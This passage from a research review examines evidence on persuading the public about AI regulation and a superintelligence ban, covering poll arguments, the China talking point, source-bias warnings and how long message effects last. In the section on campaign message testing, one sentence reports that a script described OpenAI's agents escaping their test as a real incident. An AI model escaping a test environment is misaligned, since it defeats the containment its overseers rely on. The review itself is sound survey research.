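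| Argument for testing | Convincing | Argument against testing | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% | Government should wait for evidence of a problem, because caution hurts innovation | 60% |
| Companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% | Industry can set standards faster than government | 64% |
| A program wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud | 84% | Existing laws already make companies liable | 62% |
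| Insurers used programs designed to reject claims | 82% | Companies have no interest in harming customers | 59% |
| Many programs are biased against minorities, older people and women | 77% | Officials could put their own bias into the tests | 69% |

At the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. On a scale of acceptability from 0 to 10, 70% of people rated the proposal 6 or more.

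Majorities found each argument against testing convincing, yet the proposal won easily. In the first row, 83% found one argument convincing and 60% the other, so at least 43% must have found both convincing. People evidently call an argument convincing when they see some merit in it, even if it doesn't change their minds. The share who said "very convincing" separates the two sides better, ranging from 33% to 47% for the arguments in favour and from 19% to 25% for those against.

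Opponents were most persuasive when they applied the supporters' complaint about bias to the government. This argument convinced 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats, perhaps because members of each party could imagine the other party running the tests.

We can't tell from the 79% whether the opponents' best arguments reduced support, because the Program for Public Consultation had no group that gave a verdict without reading the arguments. Without them, support might have been 90%, 65% or the same 79%. The programme found 81% support in 2024, so opinion was stable between the surveys, but that doesn't tell us how the arguments affected it in either one. If half the sample had read only the proposal, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points between the two halves.

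Even without any arguments, the description of this proposal would have slightly favoured its supporters, because it compared the tests to those for new drugs, a comparison supporters also made in their first argument.

The questionnaire included a direct rebuttal for another proposal, a ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements. Respondents first read opponents' argument that defamation law already covers the problem, and 53% found it convincing. They then read a reply that defamation cases take years, that public figures almost never win them, and that the law doesn't cover fake videos of invented events, and 82% found this convincing. They did not rate the defamation argument again after reading the reply, so the results don't show whether the reply weakened it.

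### China, innovation and state laws

A talking point is a short prepared argument that advocates repeat in the same form. Opponents of strict AI rules often say that such rules would let China take the lead, that the United States would lose useful inventions, or that companies would face fifty different state laws. These arguments raise competing considerations, so someone can make them without denying that AI is dangerous.

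Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a June 2018 experiment on competition with China. All 2,000 American participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more, and three other groups also read a short news article. One article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior official from the National Security Council. Another warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

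Participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. They also said whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. Neither the article in favour of competition nor the article with Hawking had a clear effect on either answer. The article with Musk reduced agreement with military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put this reduction at 27% in one place but call it slight in their summary, so the figure may be 0.27 points on the answer scale.

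The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment measured only what the first article added to that. Its failure doesn't show that talk of China is useless. Each article also had its own source, so the effect of the source can't be separated from the effect of the argument. Musk himself may not be why his article worked better than the Hawking article, which contained the same warning and had no effect. The Hawking article also appealed to common humanity, and the difference between their effects may be due to chance. Musk has also become a much more partisan figure since 2018.

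People's answers to the statements about competing and cooperating with China were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so wanting to compete evidently didn't stop people from wanting to cooperate. Someone who accepts the argument about China may likewise still want safety rules.

Searches found no later experiment that randomly showed some people the China argument and then asked about AI regulation or a ban. Pollsters have instead stated a possible cost of regulation in the question. In the April 2026 survey by Change Research, most voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. The firm had found much the same among 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, when the stated cost was that American companies would become less competitive. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll commissioned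 by a coalition of creative organisations that wants protection from AI.

On the other side, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found that most people care about American leadership. This is compatible with the other polls, because a person can think leadership is crucial and still rank safety above it. A brief mention of China in a survey question is much milder than a well-made advertisement about Chinese weapons, so support for strict rules might fall further in a real campaign.

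The Maryland survey included the argument about rivals in its questions on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and fire on targets without a human decision. Such a treaty is a closer parallel to a superintelligence ban than domestic regulation is. Opponents argued that countries that refused to sign, or cheated, would gain an advantage, and that the weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer. Although 60% found this combined argument convincing, 74% favoured the treaty in the end, down from 81% in 2024.

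Campaigners can also answer the China argument by changing the proposal so that it binds China too. In focus groups run by Engagious, some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment, which varies the features of a policy, in seven countries, including the United States and China. On average, participants preferred international to national regulation. The answer works only if people believe that China would keep its word, which campaigners would find hard to prove.

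The same participants preferred safety to innovation on average, whatever AI was used for, but this doesn't show how people respond when someone argues for innovation. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, a text about AI's environmental benefits may have slightly lowered support for regulation.

The promised benefits also have to be believable. Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script that argued against regulation, and participants doubted its claims that AI would rapidly improve health, lifespans, food production and the economy. They also didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or make an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Most people in the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll thought curing diseases would be a good reason to develop expert-level AI, though they could still doubt a company that promised cures.

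There is less evidence on the patchwork argument. Engagious found support for letting states pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, but that condition greatly weakens the argument, because without a federal law the alternative to state rules is no rules. The argument is also about who should write the rules, so a voter who accepts it may want one strict federal law. It could therefore reduce support for state laws without making anyone more opposed to regulation. An experiment on it should ask separately about blocking state laws and about regulating AI nationally.

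### How campaigners test talking points

Researchers can use dial tests like those run by Engagious to see which sentences gain or lose the audience's support. The firm could rewrite a weak passage between its two rounds and test it again. This is quick and gives a speechwriter much more detail than a poll.

The pro-safety script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described OpenAI's agents escaping their test, followed by possible future catastrophes, and ended with proposed rules. The firm had expected the familiar worries to make the later warnings credible, but had not foreseen that it would also need the real incident.

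Reactions to the rules depended on how the script described them. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to specific measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them. An opponent could use that doubt against a superintelligence ban, which would be particularly hard to enforce.

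The published summary gives neither the funder nor the number of participants. It presents its main finding as a compelling narrative for safety guardrails, which suggests that the client wanted to promote them. This matters most for the opposing script, because if its writers wanted regulation, they may not have made the best case against it. Participants also sat in groups and may have influenced one another, and no comparison group heard an unrelated script. The dial ratings measure whether people liked each sentence and don't show whether it would lead them to support a law.

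Researchers can avoid weak opposing arguments by borrowing them from real opponents. For *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies took its test messages from prominent people with strong views for or against AI. But most of the voters it surveyed viewed AI negatively. When they had to choose one word or phrase for it, 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". A hopeful message could do badly with such an audience even if it was well written.

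### Telling people that the source is biased

In the best recent experiment on discrediting a source, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind about one such belief over three rounds of conversation.

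Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. A control group saw a blank waiting screen. A second group read that AI systems can be biased and are not a definitive source of truth. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Democrats read about a right-wing skew and Republicans about a left-wing one. The fourth read the same warning as the third, along with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The facts and photographs were genuine.

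The table shows how far agreement with the mistaken belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Before the conversation | Average fall | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | |
| Warning that ChatGPT favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 28% has a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%. The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief entirely, from 34% to 22%. The general notice about bias made no clear difference, so the link to the other party seems to have caused the effect. This may explain why the human and AI labels used by Gallegos and colleagues hardly mattered, since neither label gave readers a reason to think the author was against them.

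ChatGPT still persuaded people who had read the warnings. The stronger warning reduced its effect by 28%, but that doesn't mean that 28% of the effect came from its reputation and the rest from its arguments. Some people in the control group may already have distrusted ChatGPT, and some who read the warning may have ignored it. The study also had no group that answered twice without discussing the belief. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a mistaken statement, and some would probably have agreed less the second time anyway. If that accounted for 0.3 points of the fall in agreement in every group, the stronger warning would have reduced persuasion by 38%, not 28%.

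The transcripts give some evidence about how the warning affected people. If they had used it as a simple cue to ignore ChatGPT, they would probably have written less or dismissed its points. Instead, those who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, according to another language model's pairwise comparisons of the transcripts. This resembles the biased processing that Petty and Cacioppo describe. But people may have argued more because ChatGPT hadn't convinced them, rather than remaining unconvinced because they argued more.

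The effect did not clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans, between strong and weak partisans, or between people who knew more and less about the topic. It might be smaller for a source whose loyalties are well known, such as Bernie Sanders, because most people in the control group had no firm opinion about ChatGPT's politics. AI scientists and safety groups that the public barely knows may be more vulnerable, for example when industry-backed groups accuse campaigners of working for Anthropic's benefit. Nobody seems to have tested whether that accusation reduces support for AI regulation or a superintelligence ban.

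### Doubt as a political tool

Opponents of regulation can also spread doubt about whether the danger is real. Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, asks whether companies might do this with superintelligence. He distinguishes scepticism that aims at better understanding from politicised scepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose. His main precedent is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven and regulation therefore premature. Fossil fuel and chemical companies later used the same approach.

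Baum saw several reasons why this could happen with superintelligence. Large companies may build it and could lose a lot of money from regulation. They could quote the many people who already have sincere doubts. And because nobody has built such a system, the uncertainty could last much longer than it did with tobacco.

In 2018, Baum found only hints of politicised doubt. Some AI academics played down superintelligence, possibly because inflated promises had led to funding cuts in the past. A few technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, dismissed the danger, but Baum acknowledged that he could only guess at their motives. Of 45 projects to build AI with general intelligence, only two dismissed the risks.

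His prediction has only partly come true. Unlike tobacco executives, the heads of several leading AI companies now warn of the dangers. The industry-backed accusation about Anthropic concerns the motives of people who want regulation, so it is closer to an attack on the messenger than to casting doubt on the science.

A more basic objection is that a claim can be true even if the person making it has something to gain. In a Carnegie Endowment (2023) commentary, for instance, the case against expecting a revolution rested on evidence that humans still played the central role in discoveries credited to AI. Later progress may have weakened that case, but showing this requires examining the evidence rather than asking who benefits from the conclusion. Calling such doubt politicised without proof of motive would itself be a way of discrediting the source. Baum partly guards against this by calling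 honest scepticism essential and taking no side on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence are also used deliberately for political ends, and that governments have concentrated on speculative future systems. Companies may profit from belief in superintelligence too, so Baum's suspicion of doubters who stand to gain should extend to believers in the same position.

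*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, a companion to Baum's paper, recommends making false claims damage the reputations of the people who spread them. It cites an experiment in which researchers wrote to randomly chosen American state legislators about the harm they could suffer if fact-checkers caught them making false statements. Those legislators then made fewer such statements. The paper also suggests spreading the message that the psychologist Steven Pinker "is unenlightened about AI", because he had wrongly claimed that nobody was trying to build AI with general intelligence. Fact-checkers can settle whether such projects exist, but not whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Yet the paper counts claims that later prove false as misinformation, even while experts still disagree about them. This means one side of an open debate is spreading misinformation before anyone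 can tell which side it is.

The same paper recommends telling the public when experts agree. It cites studies in which messages about the scientific consensus on global warming increased belief in climate science and support for policies to reduce emissions, among people across the political spectrum. A source cue can therefore persuade people even on a polarised subject. But climate campaigners can truthfully say that nearly all the relevant scientists agree, whereas experts disagree about superintelligence. If a campaigner says only that many experts are worried, her opponents can name others who are not.

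## Whether the changes last and lead to action

Nearly all the experiments described so far measured people's views only about five minutes after they read a message. Someone who supports a ban on superintelligence just after reading a warning may have forgotten the warning a month later and gone back to her earlier view. Even if she still supports the ban, she may never sign a petition, give money or change her vote.

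Lasting attitudes and action don't always go together. People often hold opinions for years without acting on them, and they may sign a petition on impulse and forget it the same day. A campaign collecting signatures online may need to persuade people for only a few minutes, but one seeking votes needs the change to last until election day.

### Whether the effects of sources fade faster

Petty and Cacioppo's model predicts that attitudes based on arguments will outlast attitudes based on cues. A researcher could test this by surveying the participants in a factorial experiment again some weeks later. In the worked example with 2,000 adults, an expert's name added 4 points to support for a ban and a strong argument added 6. Suppose 1,200 of these people answer again after a month, and the effect of the expert's name has shrunk to 1 point and that of the argument to 4. The argument would then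 have kept two-thirds of its effect and the expert's name a quarter, as the model predicts.

Even so, 1,200 people are too few to confirm it. The standard error of each effect is 2 × 25/√1,200 ≈ 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the expert's remaining effect runs from about −1.8 to 3.8 points, and nearly all of the original 4-point effect might remain. The comparison also wouldn't be quite fair, because the argument had the larger effect to begin with.

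Researchers have measured the two kinds of effect separately, on policies other than AI. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt (2021) told Americans where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on five policies, such as foreign aid and single-payer healthcare. These cues moved people about half a point towards their own party's side on a seven-point scale. Three days later, about half of the effect remained among the 773 people who completed both surveys. It lasted just as well among those who had not given an opinion in the first survey, so people weren't simply repeating their earlier answers.

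The effects of arguments and information seem to last somewhat longer. Coppock, in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, reports 18 experiments in which about half of the average effect remained after 10 days. The effects lasted longer when messages gave people new information than when they only changed the emphasis. Tappin and Hewitt also cite experiments with newspaper opinion pieces, whose effects were still about half as strong up to a month later. These results fit the model, but the studies differ in topic and follow-up interval. Tappin and Hewitt stopped measuring after three days, so the effects of their party cues might also have levelled off at half strength.

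### The 2016 essay experiment

In *AI Persuasion Experiment* (Slate Star Codex, September 2016), the blogger Scott Alexander tested the effect of long essays about AI risk on readers. He invited everyone who read his blog to take part, especially people who thought the subject was stupid, and more than 3,000 did. Each person read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their date of birth. This is almost as good as assigning the essays at random, because people can't choose the digit and it should be unrelated to their views on AI.

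Four of the essays argued that AI could be dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and 67% of readers had no idea who wrote theirs, so the experiment mostly tested arguments without a named source.

According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. All four essays did better than the placebo, but the differences between them were not significant. More specific beliefs changed little. The rating for how likely a superintelligent AI would be to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, while the rating for whether human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years stayed at 7.3. The experiment included no questions about regulation, a pause or a ban.

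The 0.5 points may include some change unrelated to the essays' arguments. A reader who analysed the published data counted 50% of the placebo group as persuaded, compared with 62% to 64% of those who read about AI risk. Another reader pointed out that participants could easily tell what an essay was meant to do, and might have given a popular blogger the answer he seemed to want. A third suspected that any essay on the subject would have worked by bringing the danger to mind. A placebo essay that discussed AI risk but made bad arguments would have tested that better.

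A month later, in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (2016), Alexander surveyed the same people again without giving them anything to read. About two-thirds of the effect remained, and all four essay groups were still more concerned than the placebo group. But about a third of the participants didn't return. A commenter counted 3,627 answers to the first survey and 2,347 to the second. The two-thirds figure would be right for the whole group if the people who left had kept as much of the effect as those who returned. If they had started with the same increase in concern and then lost all of it, only about 43% of the effect would have remained.

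Lyle Cantor's essay, *Russell, Bostrom, And The Risk Of AI*, lost much more of its effect than the others. A reader complained that it relied too much on important people being worried, and the two-route model would predict that such an essay fades fastest. However, Alexander attributed the drop to noise, and the essay was also only about a fifth as long as the others, by Cantor's own estimate.

The blog's readers are also unlike most of the public. Only about 2% of them had never heard of the debate over AI risk, 60% knew it fairly well, and 70% finished their essay. People who read long essays for pleasure are most likely to think about the arguments, so the effect may have lasted longer with them than with most voters. Among the 38% who knew only a little about the debate, concern rose by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the average. But these readers had also chosen to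 read the blog and take part.

### Three speeches and three petitions

A much larger experiment measured both policy views and willingness to act. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group read nothing, and the others read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician with no name or party. The optimistic speech said automation and AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised to promote them. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain, presented both sets of claims and made both promises. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly to continue.

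Everyone then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, and why. They could also offer to sign one of three Change.org petitions, which made the same optimistic, pessimistic and balanced cases as the speeches. The table shows the differences from the control group in percentage points. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Answer | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
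|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | (−1.3) | −3.4 | (−0.9) |
| Would sign the balanced petition | (+0.6) | (+1.3) | (+0.8) |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | (−1.4) | (+0.9) |
| Would sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | (+0.8) |

The speeches changed general views on intervention in the expected direction, but their effects on support for particular policies did not always follow the same pattern. People could choose from nine policies, including a tax on firms that use robots and stronger regulation of AI and social media. All three speeches, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, for education and training, and for a category that combined AI regulation with breaking up large technology companies. Perhaps any speech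 about AI makes people feel that the government should do something. Support for the robot tax, however, was higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces people's engagement, but only the optimistic and balanced speeches lowered willingness to sign. The pessimistic speech, the closest of the three to what campaigners for regulation say, had no clear effect. The true effect could plausibly range from a 2-point fall to a 3-point rise.

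Across the whole sample, 43% of people said they would sign a petition (45% in the control group), but only about 3%, or 320 people, signed. The survey showed the link to Change.org only on its last page, which may have reduced the number of signatures. The researchers couldn't match signatures to speeches, so their conclusion about engagement rests on what people said they would do.

### Why people might agree more and sign less

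Policy views and willingness to sign can move in opposite directions, since a person may decide that the government should do something about AI and still see no reason to sign a demand herself. The balanced speech raised demand for intervention but lowered willingness to sign, while the optimistic speech lowered both.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that the speeches weaken people's existing views and move them towards the middle. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among initial pessimists, and the other two raised concern about jobs mostly among initial optimists. A ceiling effect among people already worried about jobs could produce the same pattern.

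Their explanation also fits poorly with the fall in willingness to sign any petition, which came mainly from people who had expressed no clear view of AI beforehand and so had little belief to weaken. The researchers also point to uncertainty about who will gain and lose from AI. That could explain the effect of the balanced speech, which stressed uncertainty, but the optimistic speech lowered willingness almost as much while confidently promising a better future.

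A simpler explanation is that the optimistic speech reassured people. People who expect AI to go well have little reason to petition, and the signatures are consistent with this. In the control group, 45% of people were willing to sign a petition, including 12% who chose the optimistic one, or about a quarter of those willing. But the optimistic petition received only 12% of the signatures on Change.org, compared with 36% for the pessimistic petition and 52% for the balanced one. In Roniger's experiment, people who felt hopeful were also less likely to support a pause, which suggests that hope and action can conflict.

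In each speech, the politician also promised that the government would act, which may have made a petition seem unnecessary to readers. The pessimistic speech included the same kind of promise without lowering willingness, but its alarming content may have cancelled out the promise's effect. The researchers could have tested this by including the promise in only half of the speeches. They would also have needed to attribute the same texts to someone outside politics, such as an economist, to show that people were put off because a politician delivered the message.

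The finding is also uncertain because the decline was significant only in the United States, where each of the two speeches lowered willingness by about 5 points. The declines in Germany and Italy were 1 to 3 points. The countries did not differ significantly, so the effect might be about the same in all three.

About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered again, and the speeches no longer had any detectable effect on policy views. Battiston and colleagues note that such effects tend to be short-lived, and that Trump had been elected and the German government had fallen in the meantime. The smaller sample also made lasting effects harder to detect. If half of the pessimistic speech's 6.7-point effect had survived, a comparison with the control group would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

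Climate messages show a similar gap between opinion and action. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. The messages influenced beliefs but not donations to environmental causes, according to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the study. One of the most successful messages combined the scientific consensus with a warning about attempts to deny it. A source cue that works well on beliefs may therefore not increase donations.

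### Decay, repetition and accumulation

For *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025), Baum, Berinsky and colleagues ran three experiments on how the effects of partisan news change over time. Two of them, in July 2021, were about breaking up large technology companies, a policy fairly close to AI regulation. Participants read articles or watched a video that either supported the break-up under MSNBC branding or opposed it under Fox News branding. A comparison group got something about food. Participants then chose which of nine companies the government should break up, and chose again about a week later. The table shows how much each message raised or lowered the average number of companies chosen.

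| Message | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC articles | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Fox News articles | −0.21 | About 0 |
| MSNBC video | +0.49 | +0.23 |
| Fox News video | −0.31 | −0.11 (not significant) |

Some effects lasted at least a week, but the results are too noisy to show which kinds of message have the most lasting effects. Between 39% and 54% of participants returned, so the later estimates are less precise, and any apparent growth in the effect of the MSNBC articles is probably noise. The experiments also varied the outlet and the argument together, so they can't show whether the effects of sources or arguments fade faster.

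Repetition could help a campaign by making each person's change larger, which researchers call accumulation, or by keeping the change from fading. Baum and colleagues tried to measure accumulation in their other experiment, on legalising marijuana, by giving some people partisan articles in two consecutive weeks. But each combination of articles had at most 148 readers, so the effect of two Fox articles could have been anything from five times that of one in the opposite direction to more than five times in the same direction. The team calculated that a reliable test would need at least 12,000 people, even if the second article worked as well as the first.

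*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a preprint on climate change, suggests that repetition mostly slows the fading of a message's effect. It followed 2,588 people for up to ten weeks. Three messages were initially no more persuasive than one, but a week later 83% of the effect remained among people who had received three messages, compared with 32% among those who had received one. This advantage had disappeared after eight weeks. The finding is close to Petty and Cacioppo's view that repeated advertisements act as reminders.

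The effect of repetition may also depend on trust in the source. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes research where repeated climate messages raised support for climate measures among people who trusted scientific authority and lowered it among those who didn't. The preprint found no such backlash, so the risk to a campaign led by scientists is uncertain. Repetition can also help opponents. USC Today reports on two small studies, with 52 and 120 participants, in which climate-sceptical statements seemed more valid after repetition, even though nearly all participants accepted climate science.

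### One reading in a survey and a campaign in the world

Outside a survey, most people never see a given message. Suppose an article raises support for a ban by 5 points among survey participants assigned to read it. If one adult in ten reads it, national support rises by at most about half a point. If half the effect then fades, the increase is at most about a quarter of a point. It would be smaller if most of the people who chose to read the article already supported the ban.

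The same problem affects estimates of action. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the petitions would collect 6.8 million signatures if Americans signed at the same rate as the survey participants. This assumes that every American would be shown a petition, as the participants were.

An experiment in which people read a message once can also understate a campaign's effect, because real campaigns repeat their messages for months and people may hear them again from friends or in the news. Baum and colleagues found some signs that effects lasted longer among people who preferred partisan news to entertainment, although the estimates were imprecise. If so, an experiment that makes everyone read the same article may underestimate how long the article affects its usual audience. But one article didn't seem to start a reading habit. In the marijuana experiment, the outlet people had to read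 in the first week had no clear influence on what they chose to read in the second.

Campaigners also can't stop their audience from hearing the other side. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022) reports a four-wave experiment on climate change in which accurate news reports lost some of their effect over time, and lost more when people later read sceptical opinion pieces. Someone persuaded by a warning about superintelligence may hear the argument about China several times before the next election.
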